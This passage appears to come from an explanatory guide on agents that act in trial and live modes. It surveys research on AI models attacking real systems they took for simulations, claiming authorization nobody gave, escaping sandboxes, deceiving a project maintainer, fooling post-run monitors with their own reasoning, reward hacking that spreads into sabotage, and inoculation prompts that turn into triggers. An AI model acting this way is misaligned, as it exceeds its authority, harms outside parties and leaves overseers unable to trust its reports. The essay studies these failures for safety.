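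The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps much of the earlier review was unnecessary, but reversals are a crude measure that can miss slow-moving damage. Other organizations also have more to review. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so AI authorship itself may not be the cause.

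Automated reviewers don't get tired. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. But automated reviewers make other mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines cases where the reviewer let through actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of them, it recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it might treat "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. The law of ratification guards against the same error by requiring knowledge of the material facts.

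Adding an automated reviewer doesn't necessarily save people work either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests and about 14 percent more comments on each.

The best answer to the objection is to ask people for fewer decisions and show them more about each one. Claude Code's users reject only 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of plans. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people actually read the plans. Human review can also stop serious harm, as it did when a maintainer rejected the malicious code from AISI's agent.

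In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the value of showing approvers a command's effects. A command to delete temporary files and rebuild a program may be harmless in one project and erase the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't display. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy and gives the approver a short report of the files it changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. Caper then keeps the result or rolls it back.

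In tests with the harm hidden inside a tool, it got through in 7.8 percent of tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3 to 94.1 percent with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1 percent of matching harmless tasks. The tests used a model as the approver, so they don't prove that people would do as well, but a person who sees only the command is missing the same information that a model would be.

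At the firm, ordinary software could check every payment against its invoice, the €10,000 limit and the supplier's confirmed account. The director would then approve one page each week showing eight payments totaling €46,000 and the balance afterwards, with any changed account numbers at the top. The payment process must make exactly the payments shown on that page, and any later change needs a new approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and a first payment to a new supplier deserves similar care.

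The firm can also test whether the director's approval has become a formality. It could occasionally put a wrong account number into a plan, with the payment disabled, and see whether the director notices.

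## Whether a model knows which mode it is in

Separate tokens, a closed sandbox and a controlled commit should protect the firm whichever mode its purchasing agent believes it is in. If someone misconfigures them, the agent's own judgment may be the only protection left. This happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, when the prompt ruled out internet access but the machines were online. It would also happen if the firm told the agent that the bank was a stand-in when the agent was connected to the real one.

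*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) investigates what the models in those tests believed and whether it affected what they did. An agent can be wrong about whether a system is real and about whether it may use that system. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude apparently mistook its real targets for part of a simulation. By September, the company considered this claim too strong because it rested on what the models had said about themselves.

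### Replaying a run

A transcript records what a model read, wrote and did during a run. In resampling, researchers cut the transcript at a chosen step, edit something the model has seen, and let the model continue from there many times. They count how often it takes a particular action and compare the result with replays of the unedited transcript. In longer replays, another model simulates the responses of outside systems, so the replay doesn't affect real ones.

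The firm could test its purchasing agent this way. It would cut a transcript just before a trial payment, then run the agent from that point 50 times with the transcript unedited and 50 times with an added line saying that the bank connection is live. If the agent paid in 40 of the unedited runs but only 10 of the edited ones, the added line probably caused the difference.

Resampling doesn't rely on the model's account of its own motives, but it has other weaknesses. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth, mostly through one transcript each. Other models graded most of the results, and people could not check them all, so the company trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. An edited transcript may also look odd to the model. And a replay starts midway through a transcript, so the model may misbehave partly because it is continuing what the transcript shows it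 doing.

### Mythos 5: doubts that changed little

Claude Mythos 5 could recognize evidence of the real internet. Anthropic showed each tool output from the model's run to separate instances of the same model, without the rest of the transcript, and those instances judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

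That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the separate instances were answering a direct question and the original model wasn't. But for 72 percent of its actions, the original model described the evidence as part of the simulation rather than staying silent about it.

The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its harmful plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. By action 250 of roughly 1,880, the share had fallen to about 15 percent. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 percent of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then called that "a lazy hedge"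 and lowered it to 2 percent or less.

In the most informative replays, which started where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details. With these signs, the model said its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent either way.

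The evidence changed the model's reasoning but not its choices. So if the firm's log contains the sentence "This may be the live bank", the director can't assume that the agent paused after writing it.

A plain statement worked much better. When the researchers added one line to a tool output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Whether the target was real therefore made some difference to Mythos 5, but it changed course only when the text was unambiguous.

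Real systems seldom carry a label saying that they are real. The firm could add one by having its payment software begin every response from the bank with "Live account: payments are real". This would take almost no work, but it would help only if the software correctly identified which bank it was connected to.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tools found a sign of "this is real". This could mean the model had doubts it didn't write down, but such tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

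### How a reminder loses its effect

In other replays, the researchers inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the harmful step.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

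Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The model seems to continue partly because it has already been doing so.

The lower figures, such as the 40 percent at three turns, shouldn't be taken as the average effect of an earlier reminder. Inserting the reminder three turns back produces a transcript in which the model has already ignored it for three turns. That would be unusual in a real run, since 90 percent of replays stop at once.

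Even so, the result suggests that it is risky to state the €10,000 limit only once, at the start of a session that may last hundreds of steps. The firm's software could repeat the limit before every payment. But one replay in ten continued even when the reminder came last, so the payment software still has to enforce the limit itself.

### Opus 4.7: a real target that seemed permitted

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When researchers paused its run and asked whether its target was a real operating company, it said yes 89 percent of the time, but it also said 75 percent of the time that it was authorized to access the system. It considered it most likely that a real company had made an arrangement with the organizers of the exercise.

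The researchers then replayed the run with different additions:

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, bypass a login or scan | Total that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the target's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

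More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because Opus 4.7 already took it to be real. Its original conduct is stronger evidence, since it knew the target was real and went ahead anyway. Information about permission did reduce its activity. These results suggest that its conduct depended more on whether it thought it had authorization than on whether it thought the system was real.

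Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.7 simply obeys prohibitions, without forming any view about who is entitled to permit what. The notice and the operator's message contained prohibitions, whereas the business record only supplied a fact. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could add a purely factual statement, such as "This company has no connection with the exercise", and see whether the model still stops.

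After Opus 4.7 claimed authorization, the researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system. In every answer, the model conceded that its authorization did not cover such a system. But it raised the question of ownership or permission in its own reasoning in only 1.5 percent of replays.

Requiring the purchasing agent to name the grant behind each payment might prompt it to notice a problem. One reason not to rely on this is that Mythos 5, when researchers challenged it, changed its explanation more often than its plan. The agent should name a grant that ordinary software can look up, so that the payment doesn't depend on how persuasively the agent answers.

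### Why the same evidence works on one model and not another

Each model had a different reason for thinking it could continue. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, so a clear statement that they were real removed its reason. Opus 4.7 thought that a real company had agreed to take part, so further proof that the company was real did not remove its reason, but a notice forbidding access did.

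The models also faced different situations, which makes it hard to attribute the contrast to the models. The target Opus 4.7 found had nearly the same name as the fictional company in its instructions, which gave Opus 4.7 some reason to think the target was included. Before Mythos 5 reached the real internet, it had correctly recognized that its test environment was simulated, and it seems to have carried that belief over. Anthropic adds that it trained these models months apart and under different regimes. Nobody has reported testing both models in the same situation with the full set of edits, which would be a fairer comparison.

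The internal research model falls somewhere between the two. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When researchers replayed this stage, it reached the same conclusion 75 percent of the time. Later, it recognized a real company's name and stopped. This was apparently luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point.

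Here, the model's belief about whether its environment was real did control its behavior once that belief had entered its reasoning. When the researchers began the model's next thought with a statement that the environment was real, the model stopped in every replay. It never stopped when the statement called the environment a simulation, and it stopped in 14 percent of replays when the statement was neutral. The difficulty was getting the model to conclude from the evidence that the environment was real.

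A firm that doesn't know how its agent might justify an unauthorized payment should therefore address both mistakes. At the payment step, its software could show the agent a notice that the bank is live, the grant covers only the listed invoices, and no other payment is permitted.

### A way to stop

The internal research model began looking for other systems only after the test environment had shut down its assigned target. Its task had become impossible, and its instructions included no way to give up.

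Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model end the task with a command, without penalty, if it believed a failure in its environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid reason. In every replay from the point where it lost its target, the model quit within four turns. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40 percent of the time. The exit was therefore more effective when offered before the model had found another route to its goal.

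A model also needs a working way to end its task. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task with a command, but a misconfiguration prevented this. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into outside systems.

These results are encouraging because the remedy is simple. The purchasing agent could have a command that returns a task to the director, with the reason, when it can't pay all forty suppliers without overdrawing the account. But the replays started from a task that had become impossible, so they don't show how often an agent would use such a command to avoid work that is merely hard.

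### AISI's replays

In August, AISI could not say when the agent involved in the incident in its own tests had understood that it was acting on the real world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) took up this question for the institute in October. It replays the run in which Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project.

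The researchers edited a different part of the transcript, the summary Mythos 5 had written of its earlier work. On long tasks, a model's record of its work outgrows the amount of text it can process, so software replaces earlier material with a summary that the model writes. This step is called compaction. Mythos 5's summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so its mistake carried into everything it did next. The researchers made that wording neutral, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

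When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not, with about four clarifications, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it resume the task, it continued in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. They counted a replay as continuing if the model carried out, attempted or prepared a harmful action. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the model in 22 of 25 replays. It is worrying that the model continued in the other three, although a prohibition would normally come from the user or the system's instructions, not the model's own summary.

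These results look less encouraging than Anthropic's, where one plain line about reality was enough to stop the model from taking its original route. The position of the text may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, whereas AISI put its clarifications in a long summary of work already under way. The replay could then run for up to 50 turns. If momentum matters as much as Anthropic's reminders suggest, the facts in a summary will have less influence than the plan it describes.

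The purchasing agent's software, rather than the agent, should therefore write the mode into every summary. Otherwise, an agent that once mistook the live bank for a stand-in could carry that mistake from summary to summary for the rest of the session.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap between answers and conduct in other models too. Six of the seven models they compared frequently continued in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

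They also collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Most commonly, models cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding tool, but many human programmers have such files. Models also inferred a simulation from the date being in 2026, when the year really was 2026. A third argument was circular, because models claimed that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a real stranger, so the stranger couldn't be real.

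The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also used clearly invalid arguments more than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers conclude that it probably engaged in motivated reasoning, in which the convenience of a conclusion affects how a model weighs the evidence. They suspect that training that favors finishing tasks caused this, but they have only indirect evidence.

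### When a monitor accepts the agent's story

A mistaken belief can also mislead whoever checks the agent's work. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitoring model that reviews runs after they end. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the agent's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

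A monitor sometimes catches a problem only when it can see the agent's reasoning. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged the harm because the model had noticed it and written about it, and the tool calls and results alone did not trigger a flag. A firm could run two checks, one with the agent's reasoning and one without, and investigate whenever either finds a problem. Someone who approves the purchasing agent's payments should likewise see which bank the software is connected to before reading the agent's explanation.

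### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

Anthropic and UK AISI both built simulated exercises to learn whether newer models behave better. Anthropic gave models a task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. AISI used 100 varied scenarios and counted runs that reached the final stage of an unsanctioned attack. AISI had already run this evaluation on GPT-6 Astra before that model's release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

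| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's exercise | Final stage reached, AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both exercises, so that result is fairly reliable. The absolute rates are much less reliable. Opus 5 scored 31 percent in one exercise and 1 percent in the other, partly because AISI's column counts only the last stage. In Anthropic's exercise, the model running the simulation also tried to provoke bad behavior.

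A low rate can also result from practical obstacles. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, they mostly cited such obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a more capable model with the same attitude might overcome the obstacles.

The problem also occurs outside cybersecurity. Anthropic set software, data and machine-learning tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 percent, compared with 15 percent for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

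Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's first exercise, it had correctly written that the environment was simulated. From the firm's point of view, an agent that recognizes a trial and experiments freely is using scratch mode as intended. Anthropic is still concerned, because a model that can't reliably recognize a simulation shouldn't treat its own conclusion as permission. The instructions should therefore state which risky actions a trial allows, so the agent doesn't have to infer what it may do from how artificial the workspace looks.

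If the agent suspects it is being tested, these results can be skewed in either direction. The purchasing agent may pay carelessly if it thinks the bank is fake, which would make it look worse in the test than it is with real money. If it thinks the director is checking whether it respects the €10,000 limit, it may behave unusually well and look safer than it is.

Both effects complicate AISI's results. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent result may not carry over to real systems. The newer Claude models attacked less, but they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in one in only 2 percent of runs.

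Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside AISI's report in October, examined the nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because awareness of being evaluated has risen so much. Their reading is safer for a firm choosing a model, because an agent making a real bank payment has less reason to think it is being tested.

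Models sometimes take real work for a simulation as well. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models described their work as simulated in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. If the same rate applied to its tasks, the purchasing agent would describe about eight of every 1,000 real ones as simulated. Most of those might still end in the correct payment, but the firm couldn't count on the agent to treat the money as real.

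## Training a model to keep the modes apart

Mistaking real money for simulated money matters most if the agent acts more freely in simulations. Its developer could train it to experiment on the copied ledger and to pay carefully through the bank. But habits a model learns in one setting usually carry over to others. Researchers call this generalization, and developers depend on it because they can't train a model on every invoice it will read.

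In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The prompts in some training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments before it continued.

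### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how it spreads, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments, taken from Anthropic's own training, where those cheats worked.

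The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and fake good behavior, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers had it work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations accidentally left the model with two modes of conduct. It behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

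In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In a simulation based on AISI's incident, they told the model that it had real internet access and that no outside target was in scope. It attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. Before this training, the model had never made an unauthorized attack. It appeared well behaved in tests where nothing clearly scored its work, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem.

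Learning to cheat doesn't always lead a model to worse misbehavior. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on hackable coding tasks without first telling them about the cheats. One cheat GPT-OSS learned was to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. After training, both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but their scores stayed near zero on almost all of the misalignment tests from Anthropic's study. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a malicious character, though they concede that their training may have been too weak to produce one.

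The purchasing agent's developer should worry even if the researchers are right. The researchers' models cheated most readily on tasks that resembled their training, and the firm makes its trial payments as much like real ones as it can.

### Permission that disappears after training

Inoculation prompting is a way to train on flawed material while limiting what spreads from it. During training, the prompt permits or requests the unwanted conduct. In use, the permission is absent. Two groups described the method in October 2025, and it works roughly like this:

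1. The developers identify unwanted conduct in the training examples, such as code that passes the one visible test and fails on everything else.
2. They write an instruction that asks for exactly this conduct, and check whether it makes the model behave that way before training.
3. They add the instruction to the training prompts and leave the example answers unchanged.
4. They train the model as usual.
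5. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. They can also add one that asks for the opposite.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why this helps. Training changes a model's general habits when the model has to learn answers that its prompt gives no reason for. Answers that the prompt already asks for are less surprising, so learning them changes those habits less.

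In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, it answered new questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When the Spanish training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model never answered new questions in Spanish if the instruction was absent.

Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated those answers for three datasets. However, the models kept the narrow habit and still wrote insecure code without the instruction. By analogy, inoculation might keep a purchasing agent trained on reckless trial payments from becoming generally malicious, but not from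 making reckless payments. To prevent those payments, the developer would need an instruction aimed at recklessness.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, did target the narrow habits. They tested the method on hard-coded answers to programming problems, reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, flattery in math help and toxic replies on Reddit. It reduced all four while mostly preserving the skills the models were meant to learn. In one programming test, every training example was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions the model produced more correct solutions than before training.

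The wording of the instruction strongly affects how well it works. In the flattery test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted conduct before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to bring out harmful conduct, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues also saw early signs that the protection weakens with more training, and two of their six models became more likely to misbehave on request.

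Both October papers trained models to imitate examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried the method with reinforcement learning and found that one line presenting cheating as acceptable cut misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated almost constantly. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment on open models at AISI, and the prompt "please hack" gave the highest average misalignment of the prompts they tried. Most of their misalignment rates were low and the error bars were wide, so this result is only weak evidence against the method.

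### When the permission becomes a switch

Inoculated behavior can come back. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the security of the model's code could still bring out misaligned answers, even though it requested nothing malicious. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied such triggers more thoroughly in *Conditional misalignment*, both for inoculation and for other ways of making bad training data less harmful.

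| What the model trained on | Unwanted answers to an ordinary prompt | Unwanted answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: recipes, 20% of them poisoned fish dishes | 0% ("bored on a road trip") | 8.7% ("bored on a fishing trip") |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% (answer in a code template) |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% (question framed as class material) |
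| GPT-4.1: answers matching Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt | Almost never claims to be Hitler | Nearly 100% (the inoculation prompt) |

Without inoculation, models trained on the biography claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time. Inoculation therefore nearly eliminated the behavior in one condition and made it nearly certain in another. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In some of the models, "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the behavior, and so did even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt produced far fewer accidental triggers, so these results show how badly the method can fail rather than how it usually performs.

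Training a model on its own outputs, which is closer to what large developers do, was safer. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers this way, the exact inoculation prompt brought out misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when it learned from another model's outputs. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. Not every model showed this improvement.

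These findings matter more for a two-mode agent than for an ordinary one. An ordinary inoculated model should never receive its permission again, but the purchasing agent would receive it every evening, in a line such as "This is a trial, so you may pay anyone." A forged invoice could contain similar words. A notice at the real bank saying "This is not a trial" might trigger the conduct it was meant to prevent. Nobody has tested this with payments, so a developer who trains in such a permission should test the agent on similar wordings, including ones that say the opposite.

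Forbidding the conduct in delegated mode doesn't solve the problem if training still rewards it. Yudelson and Ivanov told their model during training that it must never cheat, but the scoring continued to reward cheating. Cheating dropped for a while and then returned, and in the transcripts they read, the model's output never mentioned the prohibition. If a developer's scoring rewards paying every supplier on time, stating a €10,000 limit in the prompt may teach the agent to ignore stated limits.

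### Strategies that work everywhere

A model could also learn the same strategy for both modes, which is to work out what earns a high score and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this tendency.

They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader prefers a certain style of code and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. With X as the style, the measure is

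grader gap = rate of X when the grader prefers X − rate of X when the grader prefers the opposite

If the first copy uses the style in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 20 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. Reversing both preferences controls for the possibility that a model might use a style more often just because it has read about it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences among other authorities changed little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

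The method also gave a sensible result on a version of GPT-OSS-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat, where the gap rose from 33 to 86 points. But the gap may not grow during training in every model. On 4 December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model. This was a course project on one model family, so it limits how widely the claim applies but does not refute the o3 result.

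Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a developer spreads the same training over 100 environments instead of two, a trick that works in only one of them gets a hundredth of the training instead of half, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 100. In *Physics of RL*, a simplified mathematical model, such reasoning can come to dominate even if it is rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough.

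Neither Højmark's team nor van der Weij's tested an agent with two modes, but their work suggests that a developer who rewards daring in trials and caution with payments may get an agent that has learned to detect what the grader rewards. The agent would look correctly trained as long as each mode's checks reward the right behavior. In delegated mode, it would be careful about the amount and the account number because the payment software checks them, but it might be careless about which supplier serves the firm best if nobody checks that choice.

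The same reasoning gives some hope, because a model can also learn that checking what it is entitled to do works everywhere, if every environment rewards checking.

### One standard for both modes

Anthropic takes roughly this approach in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models. Claude should behave the same whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. It should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply. If another agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved, and authority can't grow as it passes down a chain of agents. This last rule applies the attenuation rule for access tokens to the model's own judgment.

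The main advantage of training an agent to behave the same way in both modes is that mistaking one for the other does less damage. An agent that needs the director's permission for a €30,000 deposit on the copied ledger will also need it at the bank, whichever it believes it is using. An attacker also has no special phrase to imitate. And the firm can learn something from trials about how the agent will handle real money, which it can't do if the agent has learned to behave differently in trials.

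Applied literally, though, a single standard would make the model safe in both modes but of little use for exploration. The firm may want the agent to try the €30,000 deposit on the stand-in bank to see whether the payment software stops it. It may also want to see how a simulated merchant reacts to a bluff that would be dishonest in a real negotiation. A security team needs a model that will attack the practice target it is given.

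The conflict mostly disappears if the standard concerns permission instead of particular actions. A locksmith freely picks the locks on a practice board but asks for proof of residence before opening someone's front door, and the same morals guide both. The purchasing agent can likewise follow one rule, to do only what the firm has allowed in the current workspace. That rule permits any payment to the stand-in during a trial, but only payments of approved invoices at the bank.

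This rule still has drawbacks. An agent that can't tell whether it is in a trial has to act as if the money were real, so it will plan too cautiously when its workspace is vaguely described. It will also skip experiments that nobody thought to permit, which may include the most useful ones. Finally, the rule depends on the agent reasoning honestly about what it is permitted to do, but in Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 claimed an authorization that nobody had given it.

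A developer who needs real recklessness in trials could train a separate model for them and never give that model a bank login. Because the two models don't share training, habits can't spread between them that way. Training a second model costs more, which seems unnecessary for paying invoices but may be worth the money for attacking computer systems.

### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic examined its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series to find what in training led Mythos 5 to explain away the evidence that its targets were real. It found no single root cause. It did find biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding such reasoning.

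Flawed environments remain a plausible contributor to the wider problem. Anthropic thinks that environments where a model can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behavior. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for various faults. Its automated monitors had caught some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic's view fits the experiment with the 80 hackable environments, which showed what such flaws can do. But the experiment used a high concentration of these environments, so it doesn't show how much such flaws contributed to the summer's incidents.

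A more hopeful result came when Anthropic added more alignment environments, which are tasks meant to train good conduct, to reinforcement learning. This reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not used. Anthropic thinks the change may explain part of the improvement in its newest models, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on that test. The result is the right kind of evidence for a single standard, because the better conduct carried over to situations outside the training. However, it comes from the company that built the models, and the test measures how a model reasons, which in Mythos 5 was a poor guide to what it did.

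OpenAI reported that training on realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness improved models' conduct more broadly. Outside researchers Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small scale with GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved in subject areas the training had not covered and became more resistant to prompts that assign it a bad character. Gains were much weaker on other models. The researchers attribute this partly to the quality of their training data and partly to newer models having less room to improve.
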